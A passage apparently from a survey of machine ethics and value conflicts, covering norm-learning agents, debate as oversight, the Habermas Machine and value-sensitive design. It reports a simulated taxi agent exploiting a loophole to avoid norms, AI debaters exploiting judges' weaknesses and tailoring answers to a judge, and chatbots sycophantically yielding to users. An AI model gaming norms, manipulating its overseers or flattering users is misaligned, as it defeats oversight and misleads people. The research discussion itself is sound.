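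The agent learns to predict the reward and the number of violations that will follow each action. It picks the action with the highest reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In one of Alcaraz's illustrations, a passenger is waiting near a parking space in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping on the road would earn the taxi 100, and driving to the space at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each breaks a norm. Driving there at 50 km/h would earn 60, and driving at 30 km/h would earn 40, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h.

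Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi in a grid of ten squares by ten, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes. There were four versions of the task:

- In the basic version, the agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79.
- In a version without a time penalty before the pick-up, it earned the maximum of 140.5 without any violation.
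- In a version where a simulated operator sometimes enforced the speed limit despite an exception, it learned to obey the operator.
- In a version with a tempting short cut across the pavement, an agent allowed one violation took the short cut, and a strict agent did not.

The perfect score in the second version came partly from a loophole. Taxis carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and were allowed to speed, so the agent waited for evening before picking anyone up. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to limit it.

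The results show that an agent can learn norms with exceptions, but they give little evidence about how it handles value conflicts. In the graphs for these norms, no two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension settles every case and the system never has to use its ranking of stakeholders. If there were a tie that the ranking couldn't break, π-NoCCHIO would treat the norm as not applying, which is a questionable default. For example, if the models of a teenager and her parents were deadlocked over whether her messages were confidential, disclosing them would not count as a violation.

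### Several moral theories and uncertain outcomes

Stakeholders might also give a machine whole moral theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) leave the choice of theories to those who have to approve the machine. They compare the machine's options by *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which you imagine looking back on a decision from each possible outcome and ask whether it was right given what you knew at the time. For example, a company could make a beauty product or try to develop a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it may regret not trying to save those lives. It would have nothing to regret if it tried the drug and failed, because it accepted that risk for a good reason.

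An earlier version of the method, from 2023, compared single actions. The 2025 version compares *policies*, which specify what to do in every situation at every time. For each course of events that a policy could lead to, the program builds an argument that the policy was right. An argument for one policy attacks an argument for another, on behalf of a moral theory, if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

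1. Did the other policy's course of events violate the theory, or do worse by it, when this one did not?
2. Could one have expected beforehand that the other policy would do worse by the theory?

The second question keeps the method from blaming a decision for bad luck. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it ends in an outcome to which a theory objects, added up over the theories:

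N(π) = Σ P(h) × n(h),

where P(h) is the probability of the course of events h under policy π, and n(h) is the number of theories that object to π from the perspective of h. If every policy has some non-acceptability, there is a moral dilemma, and the program chooses the policy with the least.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with Hal, the diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some of Carla's. In a version of their example reduced to a single decision, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying if he waits. Suppose two theories rank equally, one concerned only with Hal's life and the other only with Carla's.

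| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.4 | – |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.6 | Hal's theory |
| Take the insulin | Both live | 0.6 | – |
| Take the insulin | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | – |
| Take the insulin | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | Carla's theory |
| Take the insulin | Both die | 0.1 | Carla's theory |

Hal's theory does not object when he takes the insulin and dies anyway, because waiting was more dangerous for him. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.6, and taking the insulin has 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, so Hal takes it. (The published formula counts every attacking argument separately. That doubles all the figures in this example and leaves the choices unchanged.)

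A third theory of equal rank might forbid stealing under any circumstances. It would produce an objection to every outcome of taking the insulin, which would raise that policy's non-acceptability to 1.25, and Hal would wait. Because the objections add up, whoever chooses the theories strongly influences the result.

In the experiments of Kolker and colleagues, Hal faces the choice every ten minutes until a delivery arrives, and he may be arrested on the way to Carla's house. With the two theories about Hal and Carla, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban on stealing raised this to 0.237 but did not change the choice. The ban produces an objection only if Hal actually takes the insulin, and in this version he usually dies or gets caught first. The increase probably comes from the chance that he survives two steps and avoids arrest, which is 0.4 × 0.4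 × 0.8 = 0.128.

Stakeholders can also rank the theories. An attack then fails if the policy under attack is better according to a higher-ranked theory. When Carla's theory ranked first, Hal had to wait, because any risk to her was too much. When his ranked first, any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. Both rankings gave a non-acceptability of zero. A score of zero can therefore mean that nobody has an objection, or that an objection failed because of the ranking.

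The planner took less than a tenth of a second on these problems, which had 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Who writes the rules

An obvious objection to Jiminy is that the real moral choice lies in its precedence rules, as it did for the smart speaker. If the user took precedence over the legal code when there were signs of danger, Privacy would defeat Report and the speaker would tell nobody. Liao and colleagues assume that someone has supplied these rules and say that where the rules come from depends on the application.

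Liao and colleagues include a safeguard against stakeholders who try to gain precedence by classifying a situation in their own favour, for instance as life-threatening. Before the program applies a precedence rule that depends on such a classification, it checks whether the classification survives the other stakeholders' objections. In an extended abstract also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, they argue that designers should not just settle all the foreseeable dilemmas before deployment, because stakeholders may change during a machine's lifetime and because Jiminy keeps track of who supported which decision. With this record, a family whose speaker had reported them could find the rule that put the legal code above them and contest it. However, the record would not show why the rule was right. For that, the precedence rules would have to be open to argument, as rankings are in Modgil's extended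 frameworks. Liao and colleagues did not use those frameworks, for the sake of simplicity.

The shared list of conflicts can also contain a hidden moral choice. In the example, complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy, which is odd, since the GDPR is a law that protects privacy. If one removes only this conflict, Law no longer defeats Privacy. Law and GDPR still defeat Collect, so Privacy survives and defeats Report, and the speaker stays silent. A reviewer who checked only the precedence rules would miss the effect of this conflict.

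Another objection is that people have to write the norms by hand. Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders fill in tables of situations and recommended decisions, perhaps through a website, and that engineers turn these into rules. These rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer may have the resources to write norms by hand, but ordinary users often lack the time and expertise. Alcaraz's algorithm, ARIA, instead learns the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour, by searching for the argument graph that best predicts the recorded decisions.

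ARIA averaged 91.5 per cent accuracy on six standard datasets, but these concerned votes in Congress, flowers, wine and medical diagnoses. A more relevant test used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare. The learned graph correctly predicted 98.4 per cent of the test cases. In a new case, the graph's verdict was to spare two people crossing legally rather than five crossing illegally. Anyone who disagrees can see in the graph that the verdict depends on who was crossing legally, which is an advantage over most learned models. But records of behaviour show what people did, including things they may regret, and somebody still has to supply the norm.

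Finally, stakeholders without a model have no say in the decision. The smart speaker has no model of a guest whose voice it records, or of the people an attack would kill. The potential victims' safety counts only because the user happens to have a norm about reporting threats. Designers can add stakeholders to Jiminy at any time, although they first have to decide who counts as one. Adding them to π-NoCCHIO is harder, because an agent can't follow a new norm without further training. Alcaraz also suggests removing the stakeholder models from the finished machine to protect private information, and reconnecting them if investigators need to explain an accident. This would protect a company's secrets but make it harder for outsiders to find out whose rules had shaped the machine.

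Even stakeholders who are represented by a model can't correct it during a decision. A model of teenage users would probably be based on what other teenagers had said. A girl with a violent father could say so in a dialogue, but the model could take this into account only if someone had written a norm for such cases and the machine could detect that it applied.

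## Debate before a judge and the drafting of common statements

Jiminy uses models of people who are absent when the machine decides, but two other procedures involve people directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue for their answers and a person picks the winner. In mediation, the members of a group write their opinions, and an AI system drafts a statement that it predicts they will endorse.

### The debate game

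Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. They proposed a game with five rules:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The instructions might tell the judge to choose whichever agent said the most useful true thing.
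5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

When Paul and Olga argued about his car, each tried to change the other's position. In this game only the judge's verdict counts, so an agent gains nothing by convincing its opponent. The agents improve by playing many such games during training. After that, they can answer questions without debating, and the hope is that they will give answers they could have defended.

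The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of how many primes there are up to about a million. An agent called Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about twenty steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who could not have counted all the primes, only has to check whether that number is prime.

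The general result comes from complexity theory. If each agent makes one statement, Alice can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

This means she can make a statement x after which the judge H accepts her answer to the question q, whatever Bob replies (y). Longer debates add more alternating moves. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

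Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents, one honest and one lying, saw the whole picture, named different digits and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the agents chose the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9 per cent of the time.

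### How accurate human and AI judges are

Later researchers tested debates in ordinary language. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

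Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar difference with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50 per cent. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance, but it also finished higher.

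AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which may have been chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. These judges are older or much smaller than the best current models, but a better judge may not solve the problem if the debaters also improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which debate did best of four oversight games, but success in all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Debaters may also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses, as Carro and colleagues report from recent training experiments.

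### When the judge's values decide the winner

All these experiments had an answer key. Another example from Irving and colleagues has none. A judge asks where to go on holiday, and Alice suggests Alaska, while Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. An agent that lied about passports would risk exposure, but Bali beats Alaska only for a judge who likes warm weather. Irving and colleagues say that perfect play finds the best destination if the judge can rank any two. Here, "best" means the destination this judge ranks highest.

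The same is true of S, the argument for telling the girl's parents, and P, the argument for keeping her secret. In the formula, H includes the judge's ranking of safety and privacy. Replacing a judge who puts safety first with one who puts privacy first can change the winner, even if both agents play perfectly and neither lies. The difficulty of defending lies does not help the judge choose between two honest agents.

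Debate is still useful in such a conflict because it can expose false claims about whether alerts work or whether the parents are violent. An agent can also argue that a question has no clear answer. For example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets. Similarly, an agent could argue that neither safety nor privacy comes first, but it would win only if the judge were willing to accept that.

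Irving and colleagues accepted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They wondered whether people would let a debate change their mistaken moral feelings. That worry concerns judges who are wrong, but in the conflict between S and P, the judge may have made no mistake for a debate to correct.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One language model judged repeated debates on each question between different pairs of models, and it chose the same side about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, although some of the dilemmas were easy and one side may have had the better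 case. They could not calculate accuracy because the questions had no correct answers. When they described to the debaters a judge whose views conflicted with the debaters' own, the debaters often switched to the side that would suit the judge. This would be a warning sign on a factual question, but it is harder to condemn on a question of values, because Perelman expected a persuasive speaker to appeal to the audience's own ranking of values.

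Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear, and in the 2026 experiment groups that weighted votes by confidence did best, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Weighting by confidence makes sense for factual questions, since confident judges in the experiment were right more often. But if judges disagree about values, the result depends on how many of them hold each ranking, so whoever selects the judges can determine it. Weighting their votes by confidence would also give extra power to people who have never doubted their priorities.

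### Making the judge's ethics a setting

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, accept that the judge's standards affect the outcome and let the user choose those standards. In their system, CHAL, each debater is a language model with a worldview, such as empiricism, and a structured record of its claims and the evidence for them. The debaters challenge each other's claims, and another language model, the adjudicator, rules on each challenge and reply. A debater that loses a ruling must weaken the challenged claim or something that supports it.

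The user gives the adjudicator one of eight systems of logic and one of six ethical systems. It then scores each side from 0 to 1 on logic and on ethics, and combines the two scores:

score = w_L × logic + w_E × ethics, with w_L + w_E = 1.

A side wins if its score exceeds the other's by at least a threshold τ. Otherwise the dispute stays unresolved. Suppose someone challenges the policy of alerting parents on the grounds that no study shows alerts save lives. A defender replies that a company has a duty to act when it knows a child is in danger. An adjudicator might give the challenge 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the reply 0.5 for logic and 0.9 for ethics. If τ is 0.2, each of these three weightings leads to a different verdict.

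| Weight on ethics | Challenge | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | The challenge succeeds. |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Unresolved |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | The reply succeeds. |

A different ethical system could also change the ethics scores. A utilitarian adjudicator, for example, might score the appeal to duty much lower than 0.9.

In Giovannelli and Kent's main experiment, an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated whether free will exists. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator considered logic alone or logic combined with an ethics of duty. The believer did better, with similar arguments, when the adjudicator considered only the ethics of duty. The test was small, with ten debates for each setting and the same language model in every role. The result is also odd, because whether free will exists isn't a question about what anyone ought to do. A VAF would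 rank factual arguments first, but CHAL lets the user give ethics all the weight on any question.

The setting plays a similar role to an audience in a VAF, but it is less precise because a language model has to interpret a label such as "ethics of duty". Giovannelli and Kent also warn that a weight of zero doesn't remove the values the model acquired in training. Even so, critics can contest the setting because it is explicit. A company could also run the same debate under all six ethical systems to see which conclusions hold under every one, much as an objectively acceptable argument is accepted under every ranking of values.

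### The Habermas Machine

Mediation aims for a text that the whole group can endorse, so no judge has to pick a winner. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The participants never talk to each other but communicate privately with the machine, as people do with some human mediators.

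1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
5. The participants rank the statements they are shown, and the same rule picks a winner.
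6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner.
7. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The participants rank these too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, known as the Schulze method, compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose the machine has drafted three statements about what to do when a teenager mentions suicide:

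- A: The company should always tell the parents.
- B: A counsellor should phone the teenager first, and tell the parents only if the danger is acute.
- C: The company should never tell the parents without the teenager's consent.

It predicts these rankings for five people:

| Number of people | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

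Three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins. If only first choices counted, B would come last. If every statement loses to some other statement, the method compares chains of victories by the narrowest victory in each. Near-copies of a statement don't split its support, which helps because a language model may well write the same idea in several ways.

The rule can therefore produce a compromise but doesn't guarantee one, because it picks the statement that does best in the predicted rankings even if somebody in the group would reject it. By contrast, each agent in Black and Atkinson's dialogues had a veto.

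### The trials

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The comparison covered only first drafts, and the mediators were not professionals.

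In three other sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might simply prefer the version they have put more effort into, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which some of the later statements were written without using the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their own position on each question before and after the session. They measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so this is roughly one net change of side for every five discussions. In one set of groups, the unanimous share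 rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the statements seem to have contributed to the increase.

The team then repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose again, although not on every topic. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

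These trials are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about technology, because the machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and the assembly met in spring 2023. Later work has reused and extended the procedure. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) draws on the assembly's data, and *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time to keep reading and writing. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest using mediation to add context to social media posts, expand citizens' assemblies and perhaps negotiate the wording of laws.

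Public acceptance is less certain. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) compares the British results with a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. The British trials could not detect this reluctance, because everyone in them had already agreed to take part.

### Keeping disagreement visible

Some critics object to the machine's aim rather than its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of these objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing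 magazine *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the statistics but calls for AI to support the human relationships in deliberation, which private exchanges with a machine leave out.

The most serious worry about using common statements for value conflicts is that they may hide the conflict. Everyone in a group could endorse the sentence "Teenagers' safety and privacy both matter, and companies should respond with care," but OpenAI could not use it to decide whether to contact the girl's parents. Tessler and colleagues concede that, in large groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little content.

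Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) explain in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* why hiding a conflict would matter. They draw on the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls for the principle that when reasonable people's values conflict, the conflict should stay visible in the discussion. They argue that an AI system discussing values should mark the limits of any view it expresses, point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for reasons. They call this last requirement *repair*.

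The researchers address chatbots' tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them. They wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a contestable claim, hears the chatbot's answer and then insists without giving any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of cases, and only 18.4 per cent of its revisions rested on a new reason. GPT-4o did worse on a subset of 100 conversations. It moved towards the user's view in 81.4 per cent of them, and 11.2 per cent of its revisions rested on a new reason. The chatbots did best on claims that evidence could settle and worst on personal and professional matters, where there was often no fact to appeal to.

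Developers train chatbots on people's approval of single answers, and the Habermas Machine learned from people's approval of group statements. In both cases, vague or flattering text may earn more approval than an accurate account of a dispute, so the Habermas Machine may hide disagreement. However, Vishwarupe and colleagues did not test group statements, so their figures are not evidence that it does.

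A more radical objection comes from agonistic political theory, whose best-known advocate is Chantal Mouffe. On this view, conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to disagree is a permanent and healthy part of politics, and any consensus leaves somebody out. An agonist would want the teenager who rejects every kind of alert to remain a recognised opponent of the policy, even if four other people had agreed on a wording they liked.

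The machine's designers have several replies. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". In the 2026 paper they add that common ground can mean agreeing on X and disagreeing on Y, and cite Mouffe to support highlighting legitimate differences. They regard the machine's texts as proposals that people can criticise or reject. In surveys after the trials, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

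They also found evidence that minorities influenced the text. They placed each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, using a numerical representation of meaning. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so critiques moved the text towards the minority, but people's own positions moved more often towards the majority.

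This is a good answer to the charge that the machine ignores minorities, but only a partial answer to the charge that it smooths over conflict. The weight shows where a statement lies between two positions, but not whether the statement moved towards the minority by naming its objection or by becoming vaguer. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, which is evidence against vagueness, but they found no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

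Larger groups would make the problem harder. For 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. Participants could inspect the statements at each level. But if two people at every table held the same unpopular view, that view might drop out at the first level even though 200 people shared it. *Habermolt* describes two alternatives to a single statement. Pol.is asks people to vote on many short statements and maps the resulting groups of opinion. The other method selects several statements to represent opinions in proportion to their support. Both would preserve the view of the 200 people, but without producing a position that all 1,000 share.

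### What the decision-maker receives

A debate produces a winner, so if the judge chooses S, the company knows to tell the girl's parents. But the agents that Irving and colleagues proposed can answer without debating once trained, so the company might see only the answer. To learn the case for privacy, it would have to run the debate and keep the transcript. Even the transcript would follow a single line of argument, because the agents concentrate on the point most likely to decide the result. The company would also need a record of how the judge ranked safety and privacy, since another judge might have chosen P.

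Mediation produces a statement for the decision-maker, and a good statement includes the dissent. A group might agree that a trained person should read the girl's messages before anyone contacts her parents. The statement might add that most members would tell the parents if the danger were acute, while some would never do so without her consent. The company could adopt the agreed part at once, but it would still have to decide what to do when the danger was acute and the girl refused consent. It could settle that by a vote, a negotiation or a debate before a judge whose ranking of values the group had approved.

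## Settling value conflicts in design, with the people affected

When a girl asks ChatGPT to keep her secret, its designers have already decided much of what can happen next. They have chosen whether parents can link their accounts to hers, what the reviewers see, and whether the company can send help without going through her parents. Value-sensitive design is a method for finding value conflicts during design and working through them with the people the system will affect. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed it since the 1980s, at first in research on how people use computers.

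### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat throughout a project. In a *conceptual* investigation, designers work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an *empirical* investigation, they study people, for example to find out how users rank competing values and whether users behave as they say they do. In a *technical* investigation, they examine which values the technology's features support or hinder, and build features that support the values better.

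An early project on how web browsers handle cookies, the small files that websites store on users' computers, combined all three. The researchers first concluded that informed consent requires disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and a clear chance to agree or refuse. They then judged five years of Netscape and Internet Explorer by these criteria. In 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain the possible harms and benefits. The team therefore modified the Mozilla browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Tests during development led them to add another criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent start to accept or refuse without thinking.

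Friedman and colleagues also distinguish *direct* stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from *indirect* stakeholders, who don't but are still affected by it. Designers of computerised medical records often considered hospitals, insurers and doctors but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. In another project, researchers studied large screens that could give windowless offices a live view of the plaza outside. The screens could benefit office workers, but the camera also filmed people crossing the plaza. The researchers surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the pictures went to one viewer or to millions.

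For parental alerts, the direct stakeholders include the girl, her parents and the reviewers. A friend whose problems she mentions is an indirect stakeholder, because a reviewer may read about him too. Jiminy would leave this friend out unless someone had written a model for him. In value-sensitive design, someone also has to think of him, but looking for indirect stakeholders is part of the method.

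### From values to requirements

A programmer can't implement "respect privacy" directly. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, recommends a *values hierarchy* with three levels, from top to bottom: values, *norms* that state what respecting a value means in a particular context, and *design requirements* that state what the system must do. In his example of a health app, the requirements depend on which of three conceptions of privacy the designers adopt. The last column of the table applies the same conceptions to an alert system.

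| Privacy means | Norm | Requirement for the health app | Requirement for alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: others do not know | Collect and reveal as little as possible. | Store data anonymously if possible, and delete it after some time. | Send no alerts. |
| Control: people decide who learns what | Obtain informed consent. | Let users choose who sees which data, and change their minds later. | Let teenagers name in advance the adult to contact. |
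| Contextual integrity: information goes only where sharing it is appropriate | Follow the norms of each relationship. | Build in rules about who may receive which data, such as a doctor but not an employer. | Allow alerts to a counsellor but not to a school. |

The chosen definition of privacy can reduce the conflict between telling someone and keeping the girl's secret. Any alert demotes privacy if it means secrecy, but if it means control, an alert to an aunt she named when she opened her account may respect it.

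Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what a requirement is for. A company might email parents so that an adult reaches the girl quickly, and want that for her safety. Contacting another adult might then work as well. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, gives a similar hierarchy for autonomy. One norm is not to steer users' decisions, and one requirement is to show them the pros and cons of different options. The guide adds that these steps are translations, not deductions, so people who agree on a value may still disagree about what it requires.

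Van de Poel lists four things stakeholders can disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means, and what it requires of the design. A value-based argumentation framework lets audiences differ only about importance.

### When requirements conflict

Van de Poel describes four strategies for handling conflicts between values. Engineers often try to *optimise*, scoring each design on each value and choosing the best overall. To do this, they need to know more than how the designs rank on each value.

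| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Email the parents | Have a counsellor phone her | Do nothing |
| Low cost | Do nothing | Email the parents | Have a counsellor phone her |
| Her trust | Have a counsellor phone her | Do nothing | Email the parents |

Two of the three values favour the email over the phone call, two favour the phone call over doing nothing, and two favour doing nothing over the email. Counting values therefore leads in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voters that also applies here. With three or more options, no rule based only on such rankings can meet all of these conditions:

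- It always produces a consistent overall order.
- It follows the values when they all agree.
- It compares two options without regard to a third.
- It does not let one value decide everything.

The company could escape the theorem by measuring all the values on a common scale. In cost-benefit analysis that scale is money. But people put a lower price on a piece of nature when asked what they would pay for it than when asked what compensation they would want for giving it up. Some values, such as friendship, also seem to rule out being traded for money, because someone who would betray a friend for enough money has arguably misunderstood what friendship is.

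*Satisficing* needs no common scale. Designers set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. In the 1990s, refrigerator makers had to replace the coolant CFC 12 after a ban on such chemicals. Coolants that break down quickly in the atmosphere tend to be flammable, so protecting the environment conflicted with safety. Two engineers had set limits for toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime, and only one of the main candidates, HFC-134a, met them all. In other cases, several designs may pass, or none may. A threshold can also exclude a design that narrowly misses one limit but does far better on everything else. Someone also has to set the limits, and others may disagree with them. Environmental groups thought the limit on atmospheric lifetime was too lenient because it allowed a coolant that contributed much more to global warming than the flammable ones.

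That dispute ended when the industry *respecified* safety. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification institute approved the refrigerator as safe. Safety now meant that the refrigerator as a whole was unlikely to explode, rather than that the coolant would not burn. Other European manufacturers later switched to coolants such as propane and isobutane. This strategy is risky because a new specification may weaken the value in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a company could redefine privacy as a promise that only trained staff will read the girl's messages, and claim that this resolves the conflict.

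Engineers can also look for a design that doesn't exist yet, a strategy that Van de Poel calls *innovation*. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off an estuary called the Eastern Scheldt. Environmentalists and fishermen objected, because without tides and salt water the estuary would lose much of its wildlife and its fishing. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open except when a flood threatened, and the Dutch eventually built one. The barrier was still a compromise, because a permanent dam would have been safer and raising the dikes would have been better for wildlife.

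The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* makes an optimistic case for innovation. If only practices conflict, people can redesign them instead of ranking the values. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, think some pairs of values conflict only in certain circumstances, while others always do. For example, frugality conflicts with quality when a sturdy table costs twice as much as a flimsy one, but not when the sturdy table is half price. They call two values *inherently* conflicting if every action in every state either promotes one and demotes the other or leaves both unchanged, and give the example of a free-market economy and a regulated one.

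By this definition, safety and privacy do not inherently conflict, because an email that reaches a violent father demotes both. This is little help to a designer, who needs an action that promotes at least one of them without demoting the other. Even if every existing option fails, such an action may still be possible, because the definition covers only the actions in the model and a designer could invent a new one.

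The strategies work better together. Designers can first exclude any option that would breach a clear moral duty, then look for new designs, and trade off values only among the remaining designs.

### Dams and flows

When stakeholders disagree, designers can also sort features by how people react to them. A *value flow* is a feature that most or all stakeholders want, and designers should usually include it. A *value dam* is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, and designers should avoid it. In the Eastern Scheldt, complete closure was a value dam because environmentalists opposed it, and so was building no barrier, which the government's water agency opposed. A barrier with gates that could open and close was a value flow.

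Suppose twenty teenagers, parents and clinicians rate features of an alert system. The designers decide that a feature is a dam if at least four people strongly oppose it, and a flow if at least fifteen support it.

| Feature | Welcome it | Strongly oppose it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number of a crisis line | 18 | 0 | Flow |
| Ask at sign-up which adult to contact | 15 | 2 | Flow |
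| Have a counsellor phone her | 11 | 3 | Neither |
| Email the parents without warning her | 12 | 5 | Dam |
| Never tell anyone without her consent | 6 | 9 | Dam |

The method protects minorities better than a vote would. A majority welcomes the email, but the designers drop it because five people strongly oppose it. The Habermas Machine's voting rule, by contrast, uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength.

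The cut-offs are arbitrary, though. If three strong opponents were enough for a dam, the counsellor's call would also be dropped, and if it took six, the email would be reinstated. Stakeholders who realise that strong opposition works as a veto have a reason to exaggerate theirs. Dropping both the email and the consent rule also doesn't settle what the company should do if a girl is in acute danger and has named no adult.

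Stakeholders can also discuss the conflict. Van de Poel hopes they may reach what John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which they accept the same requirements although they still disagree about the values behind them. Black and Atkinson's software agents could similarly agree on a restaurant, each for its own reason.

### What happens when people discuss values

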